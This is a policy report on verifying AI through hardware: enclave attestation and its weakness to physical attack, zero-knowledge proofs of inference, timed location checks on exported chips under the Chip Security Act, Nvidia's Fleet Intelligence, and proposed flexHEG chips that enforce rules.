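
Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers. To fake the result, someone would then have to defeat every enclave or persuade the verifier to accept only the false result. But the weights and secret questions would also be in more places, and a thief could steal them by breaking just one enclave.

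### When the operator can touch the machine

The most serious problem for a regulator is that the operator physically possesses the server. In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access could defeat commercial enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes the findings and names products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to Intel, two of the attacks can expose the keys that sign attestations for one of its enclave designs. The operator could also read the weights and test questions.

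The chipmakers do not claim to prevent this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describes physical attacks as out of scope and offers no plan to mitigate them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also excludes them from its guarantee. This exclusion is common. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey covering several vendors, also places hardware attacks out of scope.

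Policy documents can make stronger security claims than the manufacturers do. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access". The Cambridge paper, published a few months before the chipmakers' statements, also relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Its prototype has some practical protection because Amazon's staff, not the model provider's, have access to the servers, but that protection would disappear if a developer ran the same kind of test in its own building.

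In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that a full remedy requires hardware changes and that waiting for them isn't realistic. He proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for the chip's unique identity number. A verifier could then confirm that an attestation came from, say, a particular cloud company's server rather than one in the attacker's office. The extra check takes only a few milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips.

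This works only if the certifying organisation is not the one under suspicion. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach its machines. If an AI developer owns the data centre, the certificate only confirms that the developer has physical control of the chip. A regulator should therefore weigh the signature according to who holds the server. A signature from an independent cloud company is good evidence against accidental substitution, a dishonest employee at the model provider or a remote attacker. One from the developer's own data centre is still useful against mistakes and casual cheating, but it should not settle a case in which the developer has a strong motive to deceive.

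A regulator can have the test run on a machine under its control, as the European Commission's planned testing environments would allow. Controlling the machines that run the public service is harder, since no regulator is likely to house all the servers of a popular chatbot. The regulator could instead inspect some of the servers, require security cameras and restricted access, or ask an independent operator to rerun a sample of customers' prompts. Treaty verifiers could do something similar with segments of a training run, as a later section discusses.

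### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip, because its security depends on mathematics and an operator can't forge one by tampering with the server. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a fingerprint that prevents it from switching to different weights later. It then turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a proof that a particular output satisfies them. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

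Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the costs:

- One proof for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single GPU.
- Proving one step of fine-tuning, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.
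- A recent system proves whole generated texts at 86 to 174 tokens per minute, but for models with at most 270 million parameters.

By comparison, a well-configured GPU enclave adds about 1% to 3% overhead to a reply. The overhead of proofs also depends heavily on the method and hardware. One company claims in a blog post that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues note that the post has not been peer reviewed. The claimed speed is at least 18 times that of the recent system, with a model more than 100 times as large, so it needs independent confirmation.

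Some earlier estimates now look too pessimistic. *DiFR* (2025) cites a calculation that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The calculation assumes a new proof and commitment for every token. However, Xia and colleagues describe systems that prove a whole reply at once, and a provider can reuse a commitment until the weights change.

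These proofs suit audits better than public services because the provider has to prove each test answer only once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose an input and check that the committed model reaches a claimed score on it. For 512 tokens, proof times ranged from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, 500 test inputs would take about 18 hours on one GPU. These times cover the model's main operations but may not include all of them.

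Unlike with an enclave, the provider normally has to see the test questions because it produces the proof, and it could train its next model on them. A proof also has the same gaps in coverage as an attestation. If the equations include only the weights, the pharmacy company could change its system prompt or filter without affecting the proof.

A regulator could use proofs for spot checks. The provider would commit to every reply when it sent it, and the regulator would later choose some at random for proof. At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU could prove about 100 replies a day from a 13-billion-parameter model. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of replies, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If it had done so for 1%, the chance would be about 63%.

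Honest providers would also have to make some changes for spot checks. The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model's arithmetic to integers or fixed-point numbers, while GPUs usually run it with floating-point numbers. The rounding differences could make an honest reply fail the check, so the provider might have to serve the converted model to the public.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, which commits to a record of the calculation in a few milliseconds and then opens only part of it for inspection. An older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. The newer proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and includes some of the model's weights. A provider might accept that for occasional checks by a regulator but object to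 giving such proofs to every customer, since a customer who collected enough of them could begin to reconstruct the model.

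## Location checks on exported chips

A chip that can sign a test result can also sign a reply to a server, and the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress, such replies would count as evidence that exported AI chips have not been illegally diverted, chiefly to China. The bill explicitly names hardware evidence, whereas the audit laws let the auditor decide whether to ask for it.

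### The evidence of smuggling

American law forbids unlicensed exports of advanced AI chips to China. The authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers anyway, many through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Investigators have traced much less in detail. C4ADS, a nonprofit, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the American and Singaporean governments are investigating. These purchases don't prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

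Prosecutors allege smuggling on a larger scale. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Four months earlier the department had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. A House committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model. This evidence doesn't give a reliable total for smuggled chips, because charges are only allegations and successful smugglers leave few records.

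The routes C4ADS identified included shell companies and purchases in the name of research projects. An exporter's paperwork for such a sale could be in perfect order, but it would show only who was supposed to receive the chips, not where they were six months later.

### How a timed check works

A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 4 ms, the signal can have travelled at most 800 km in total, so the chip is within 400 km:

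maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and an American official suspects they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore queries one of the chips. A signal would take at least 26 ms to travel through fibre to Shenzhen and back, so a reply within 4 ms shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen.

A reply after 40 ms would show very little, because it could have come from Shenzhen or from the building next door over a congested network. Indirect cable routes, router queues and the chip's processing time can delay a reply but not speed it up, so the response time gives only an upper bound on the distance. The server can repeat the query many times and keep the fastest reply, because one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. If every reply is slow, the location is unconfirmed and someone may have to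 visit.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per ms, which is faster than light travels through fibre. A cautious verifier would therefore use the radio figure as the speed limit unless it knew the whole route was fibre.

| Fastest reply | Maximum distance at 200 km per ms | Maximum distance at 300 km per ms | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
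| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal stayed in fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

The 4 ms reply only places the chip within 400 km of Singapore, a circle that includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. With servers in several cities, the verifier can draw a circle around each and place the chip where they overlap. Ruling out China is usually easier than confirming a particular country, but it becomes difficult near the border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 ms to rule it out, even assuming the signal travels through fibre.

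### Tying the reply to the chip

The server also has to verify which chip replied. Otherwise the company could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. So the server sends a new random number each time for the chip to sign, as in an attested test. A computer in Singapore could forward the number to Shenzhen for signing, but the extra distance would measurably delay the reply.

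The signing has to be quick. During the 1.2 seconds that the *EnclaveX* attestation took, light in fibre could travel 240,000 km, so the check would show only that the chip was within 120,000 km of Singapore, which is three times the Earth's circumference. A practical design would do the slow attestation first, use it to set up a temporary key inside the chip, and then time a much shorter exchange with that key. The verifier should also be wary of subtracting an allowance for the chip's processing time, because if the allowance is 5 ms too long, the chip can be 500 km farther away than calculated.

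Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the location check from an approved location while the chip was elsewhere. Smugglers have physical access to the chips, as operators of commercial enclaves do, and a stronger motive than most to attack them. A dishonest operator of the timing server could also report false delays. Attacking thousands of chips would probably cost much more than attacking one, so the check should be better at deterring bulk smuggling than at tracking a single valuable server.

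The simplest way to avoid a timed check is to disconnect the chip. The chip then sends no reply, which could equally mean that it has failed or that its owner keeps it offline for security. A regulator needs a list of the chips that should reply and the staff to investigate those that don't.

### How the bill changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification. A July draft, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed this to "secured by" and extended the deadline to a year. The new wording matters because an inspector's visit can secure a chip without anyone installing anything on it. The July draft also listed the mechanisms that would count and added a clause about kill switches, which can turn off a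 chip remotely.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga submitted another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares that text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with Cotton's original.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
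|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Advanced AI chips on the export control list, and computers containing them | Similar products, but only those for data centres; excludes central processors and network switches |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that implements location verification | Site audits, statements by reliable companies, timed replies, or others that Commerce accepts |
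| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Checks on what chips compute | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
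| Changes to hardware | Not ruled out | Nothing directs Commerce to require them for location checks |

The claim to be verified is weaker in Huizenga's later bill than in Cotton's. Cotton's bill treated a chip in the wrong place as a problem even if it had moved from Singapore to Malaysia. Huizenga's covers only illegal diversion to countries under an American arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. Timed checks are better suited to the weaker claim, because one fast reply can often show that a chip is outside China but can rarely show which country it is in.

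The duty to report may have become optional between March and June. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text as calling for a rule that "includes a reporting requirement", but the wording in June was "may include". The committee's text also called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text instead called for verification consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write, so a cautious department could set a fairly undemanding standard.

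The kill-switch clause means only that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions. It doesn't forbid Commerce to require one, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The next section discusses a separate proposal for chips designed to restrict how people use them.

### The bill's status

The House passed its defence bill in July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Sen. Jim Banks, reported that Senate Democrats blocked debate that month because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. By November, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense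 bill* (2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three bills into the combined defence bill on 3 December. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, the combined text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but its final wording could still differ from the June text. The detail most worth checking is whether reporting is compulsory.

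If the President signs the bill in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce will have to send Congress its recommendations by about July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027. It will then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and perhaps two more years to require them. Rehman objects that AI is moving much too fast for this timetable, though Commerce could act before the deadlines.

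### What an exporter could offer as proof

Exporters could satisfy the June text with several kinds of evidence, and only one of the mechanisms it names relies on the chip.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Who could falsify it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic site audit or inventory | An inspector's count of the chips | The operator, by preparing for the visit; the inspector | Where the chips are between visits |
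| Periodic statement by a reliable company | The company's word that it has accounted for all the chips | The company or its staff | Whether its control was as continuous as it says |
| Timed reply to a trusted server | A signed message and its delay | Anyone with the chip's key; whoever runs the server | Why a silent chip is silent; who is using the chip |

The bill uses "attestation" in its older sense, to mean a signed statement from the company rather than evidence from a chip. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to one that does, or satisfy Commerce that it is reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Ireland could reasonably meet that standard. A signed statement from a small firm that resells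 servers in Malaysia would be poor evidence. Much of the law's value will depend on whether Commerce uses its power to set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, noticed a weakness in the bill's wording, which describes site audits as "periodic". An operator who knows that the inspector comes every June can arrange for the right chips to be there then. "Periodic" does not rule out random or short-notice visits, which nuclear inspectors use alongside scheduled ones, but the bill doesn't require them.

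Commerce would also be allowed, though not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Without it, officials could confirm that 900 chips had replied but not know that the exporter had shipped 1,000. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use it later.

The rule would miss some chips. It applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so chips already in foreign data centres would need no mechanism unless they moved. Chips inside the United States would not need one either, and a smuggler who bought one there would probably not have a mechanism added before shipping it out. The June text also covers only products for data centres, whereas some of the processors that C4ADS traced belong to the AD102 series, which Nvidia also puts in gaming cards.

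The checks would cost the government little. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that under the version the House committee approved, Commerce would need ten more employees and about $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences, but they could not inspect many data centres, so companies would do most of the checking. CBO puts the cost to companies that don't need a licence below its threshold of $214 million a year, because they would only have to hand over information they already have. It does not count what licence holders would spend on the mechanisms, because nobody is entitled to an export licence and the conditions attached to one are not legally a mandate.

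Better records would also affect who is liable. In a June letter to Nvidia about its export compliance, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited official guidance that several export rules depend on what a company knows about a product's use and user. A chipmaker that receives location reports will find it harder to say it didn't know. Under a voluntary system, that could discourage chipmakers from collecting the reports.

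### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, which sells the chips that Congress is most worried about, has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence that can estimate where they are. It began in December 2025 as software for managing data centres. The customer installs a program that collects readings from each chip and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that the software uses those readings and network delays to estimate a chip's location.

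Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because an operator could decline to use it. During 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. They will be able to show the results to Commerce Department auditors. Nvidia also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

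Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is evidence that the software can run at scale, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't measure how well the tool detects diversion. The count excludes chips that don't report, which are the ones an export official would want to find.

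The strength of the evidence depends on the chip's generation. According to TecnoAndroid, the tool can cryptographically attest to the authenticity and configuration of Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It also supports the older Hopper generation, but without that attestation. Hopper includes the H200 and the H100, which appears in the C4ADS findings. For Hopper chips, an auditor must put more trust in software on the operator's own servers. Attestation doesn't prove where the newer chips are, and Nvidia has not explained how the audits will verify location.

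The public has so far learned very little from the audits. News reports of the November announcement mention no results, such as how many chips failed to report or were found in the wrong country. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia had not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. A useful first report would state how many chips Nvidia had sold to the audited companies, how many replied from an acceptable distance, and what happened to the rest.

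Before the November announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. If that is accurate, it is decent evidence that the chips were in place when Nvidia counted them. But Nvidia had sold the chips and had an interest in the result, so investigators would want to repeat the count, compare it with sales records, and find out who had been renting the chips.

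### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replied in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him the requirements were feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

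Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than Foster's recollection. It shows that Nvidia can estimate the location of chips whose owners cooperate. It is less clear whether Nvidia can catch an owner who is trying to deceive it, and the association is right that nobody has published a large test of that. But the bill requires less than the objection implies. It limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and an exporter could rely on inspections if timed checks didn't work.

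In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could find and use them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off-switch, since an attacker who took control of one could shut down computers at hospitals and banks. It is weaker against a timed check, because a chip can sign a random number without accepting any command to stop working. The Fleet Intelligence software cannot disable a chip, and it is open source, so customers can look for hidden functions.

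Some risk remains, because any program that answers outside messages gives attackers a new target. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would also interest spies. The bill requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity in any stronger mechanisms, and to study whether those mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

Foreign customers may also object, with some reason, to an American company, and through it the American government, watching their equipment. A timed check needs to reveal only a chip's identity and rough distance, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, temperature and how heavily each chip is working. A competitor or a foreign government could use that data to learn something about a company's plans. Customers who object could buy chips made elsewhere. American firms would then lose sales, and the buyers would be outside the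 system of location checks.

The June text addresses this in several ways. Commerce would have to allow for countries with strict data laws and compare American chips with foreign ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, and it would recommend whether to relax export controls for chips with approved mechanisms. A buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might well accept a location check in exchange for quicker access to better chips. The check would be easier to accept if it collected only the signed reply and its delay than if it sent a full set of readings to Nvidia.

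### When the user is somewhere else

If a Chinese company rents chips in Singapore over the internet, the chips will still pass every location check. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with such remote access. Eastland describes it as a first step toward blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. Compliance with this rule depends on who uses the chips, so checking it requires completely different evidence.

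The rule's limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 TPP. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s.

TPP measures the size of a cluster, not the total computation in a training run. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, so a customer who stayed under the limit could still reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after more than a year.

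A cloud company would check compliance by looking at its customer's identity and ownership, the contract, the payments, and the logs that show how many chips the customer used at once. Most of this is documentary evidence. A customer could hide behind a shell company, as some hardware buyers have, and a cloud company that wanted the business might not ask many questions. A customer could also split the work between providers. If it rented 800 H100s, half from each of two providers, neither provider's records would show more than 400.

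Chips could sign records of which account they were working for, so a verifier could add up the chips assigned to each account. But an account name is only as reliable as the identity check behind it, and nothing about the chip can show who owns the company paying for the account.

The rule may also need firmer legal support. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and backs legislation that would explicitly authorize the rule in federal law. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. If both pass, the Chip Security Act could require an exporter to show Commerce where its chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act could require a cloud company to show who is using those chips.

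## Policy memos that propose rule-enforcing chips

A location check can show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Some engineers want AI chips that could prove what they have computed and block computations that break a rule. Nobody sells such a chip, so the case for one rests on policy memos and design reports.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published one of these memos in a collection of proposals for using AI in science and security. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that governments now have to choose between tolerating misuse of AI and intruding on the people who use it. Better hardware would let developers prove particular facts about a model without handing it over. They compare it to the odometer, which allowed used-car sellers to prove how far a car had been driven. (Dishonest sellers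 learned to wind odometers back, so the comparison also suggests what could go wrong.)

### What the memo promises and what it would cost

Ammann and Dalrymple list seven uses for the hardware:

1. Evaluation: proving that a model passed a test, and revealing nothing else about it.
2. Training compute: proving how much computation went into a model, or stopping a run that passes a limit without a licence.
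3. Location: proving where a chip or cluster is, and applying different rules in different places.
4. Safeguards: proving that a model has certain safety features, or that its training data left out certain material, such as data useful for making biological weapons.
5. Theft: encrypting a model's weights on the chip.
6. Sabotage: confirming that a training job is exactly the one the developer specified.
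7. Export: selling chips and models together, so that the model runs only on hardware that keeps its safeguards in place.

An attested test already provides a version of the first, and timed replies provide a version of the third. The limits on training and the conditions on exports are more ambitious because they require the chip to enforce a rule as well as report a fact.

In the memo, Ammann and Dalrymple ask for about $30 million over three years. The money could fund a programme like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with several teams competing, or a Focused Research Organization, typically a nonprofit set up to solve a single technical problem. They want the work done in the open and advise against spreading the money across academic grants. They doubt that companies would do the work unprompted, because no firm has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

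The money would pay for a prototype that aims to work in a realistic setting. That is technology readiness level (TRL) 5 to 6, on a scale engineers use to rate maturity from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in use. Industry would then take over development. But the memo argues for urgency. Ammann and Dalrymple want the technology in the data centres that companies build over the next few years, which they expect to hold most of the world's future AI hardware. A prototype that takes three years would miss much of that construction.

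### A second processor beside the AI chip

The memo is based on a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple (2025), propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. In the version the memo adopts, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. This lets the guarantee processor observe and encrypt the data without relying on the AI chip.

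Based on what it observes, it can sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP", permit a computation after checking for a valid licence, or prevent a computation by blocking data it needs.

A chip that enforces rules needs a stronger enclosure than one that only reports. For reporting, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because an inspector can find the damage later and stop trusting the chip's reports. But an operator who breaks open a rule-enforcing chip could keep using it, so that chip needs a tamper-responsive enclosure. Such an enclosure might monitor a fine conductive mesh in its walls and, if someone cuts the mesh, wipe the keys and destroy the chip. To destroy the chip, Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing fuses inside it, discharging a capacitor through it or, more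 experimentally, igniting a reactive material on its surface. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip.

Banks and governments have long used sealed processors to guard cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale held the highest rating under the main American certification scheme, and nobody had publicly broken one, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. They still think a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They can't estimate what this would cost per chip, which matters a great deal if the cheating requires thousands of chips.

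The rules are software, and the guarantee processor accepts a new version only if enough authorised parties have signed it, for example four out of five governments. Rewriting the whole system could require more signatures than changing a number within an agreed range.

### A cap on linked chips

Suppose a rule allows anyone to link up to 1,000 chips but requires a licence for a larger cluster. An operator wants to link 1,200. Petrie and Aarne describe a seven-step procedure for forming a cluster, and the cap could work through it as follows:

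1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data, giving each one's identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the chips to which it will send data.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission and for those chips' public keys. (In a decentralised version, it looks the keys up in a stored table.)
4. It generates a random session key for encrypting its outgoing data.
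5. It sends the session key to the approved chips, encrypted so that only they can read it.
6. The receiving chips decrypt the key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

The cap takes effect at the third step. A chip configured only to report would let all 1,200 chips link and sign a record of it. A chip configured to enforce the cap would check for a licence and, without one, withhold the keys, so the chips could not decrypt the data they received. The decentralised version would also need to check that every chip had received the same plan. Otherwise the operator could show each chip a plan for a small cluster and then join the clusters together.

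The encryption seems to need only a small share of the chip's computing power. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, and Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations. That is 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity for 8-bit operations.

Even if nobody breaks the encryption, the operator could form two permitted clusters of 600 chips and train one model across both over an ordinary network. The rule therefore also has to limit how much data leaves a cluster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, the US Commerce Department has raised the idea of limiting data transfer outside an approved group of chips to 1 gigabyte per second.

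That limit may be too loose. Ansari cites a training run, INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending all of it every 38 minutes requires about 9 megabytes per second, less than 1% of the limit. A 405-billion-parameter model would need about 355 megabytes per second, still under the limit. Nobody has shown that training with so little communication works well at the largest scale, but Ansari also found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without restricting ordinary scientific computing.

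A signed report from these chips would be good evidence of which of them exchanged keys. It would not rule out that the operator has ordinary chips elsewhere, or that two small clusters are cooperating.

### Meters and licences that expire

Two reports from January 2024 set out many of these ideas. According to Ansari's summary, RAND's report pointed out that the H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and network traffic, and proposed adding limits set by a licence. Under its "offline licensing" scheme, a chip would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. RAND compared this to a commercial Intel product that unlocks features for paying customers. The other report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated how long such mechanisms would take to build.

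The existing counters are the cheapest starting point for a meter, but Ansari considers them the weakest against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Petrie has proposed scattering about 10,000 security blocks across each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and would disable part of the chip when the allowance reached zero. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough for a block that includes defences against physical attacks.

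The flexHEG meter has to add up work across many chips without counting any of it twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 it receives from B, counting its own work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. When two entries for the same chip differ, it keeps the higher one. For a million chips, this record takes up about 30 megabytes.

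Developers could also evade the limit by stopping a run just below it and feeding the half-trained model into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the chip could require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or accept only data that someone had registered months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take more than two years. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers, because it would apply to fresh training data that no auditor had checked.

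The scheme assumes that the guarantee processor can count the operations its own chip has performed, and the total can't be more reliable than that count. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting the count by reading the chip's counters, scanning its instructions or estimating from its power use.

Licences make enforcement possible because an owner could block a command to stop, but can't create a licence that was never issued. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring updates about every three months, and each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. A licence can arrive by any route, so the chip needs a trustworthy clock but not an internet connection. If the chip counts its own working cycles instead, an operator could leave it idle and save the licensed time for later.

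### How the memo compares with the state of the engineering

Ansari's review sorts 20 mechanisms by function. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Each mechanism gets at least one of four feasibility ratings, and some get two because a simple version is more developed than a strong one.

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | TRL 7–9 | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
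| Near-term | TRL 4–6 | Location checks by software, chip registries, limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | TRL 2–3 | On-chip metering, flexHEG reports, hardware off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | TRL 1 | Caps on linking built into the chip, training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

Most of what the memo proposes is in the third row. If the proposed three-year programme reached its target of TRL 5 to 6, flexHEG would move up one row, to "near-term". The cap on linked chips is in the bottom row.

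Four of the six mechanisms that Ansari considers most important for verifying a treaty also require R&D: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG reports and off-switches. The other two, physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment, are available now, at least in basic form. A domestic regulator is better off because it can start with cloud records and identity checks.

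Ansari's ratings are one person's reading of published work, as Ansari acknowledges, and they go out of date quickly. For example, the main limitation given for trusted execution environments had already eased by June. Classified or proprietary work could also be more advanced. But some of the researchers Ansari cites are more pessimistic. One group calls hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative", and another rates on-chip mechanisms at low readiness because it found no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of one flexHEG component, which measures a chip's power use. As of April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attack.

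Estimates of the time needed are also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne think it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in flexHEG to displace others in frontier development. They base 2.7 to 3.9 years of that on data about how quickly new Nvidia chips have made older ones uncompetitive. The other one to four years, for changing the chip designs, is what they call a rough estimate. They think deployment could take two to four years if engineers could easily add the parts to existing machines. The CNAS figures, which Ansari relies on, are 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

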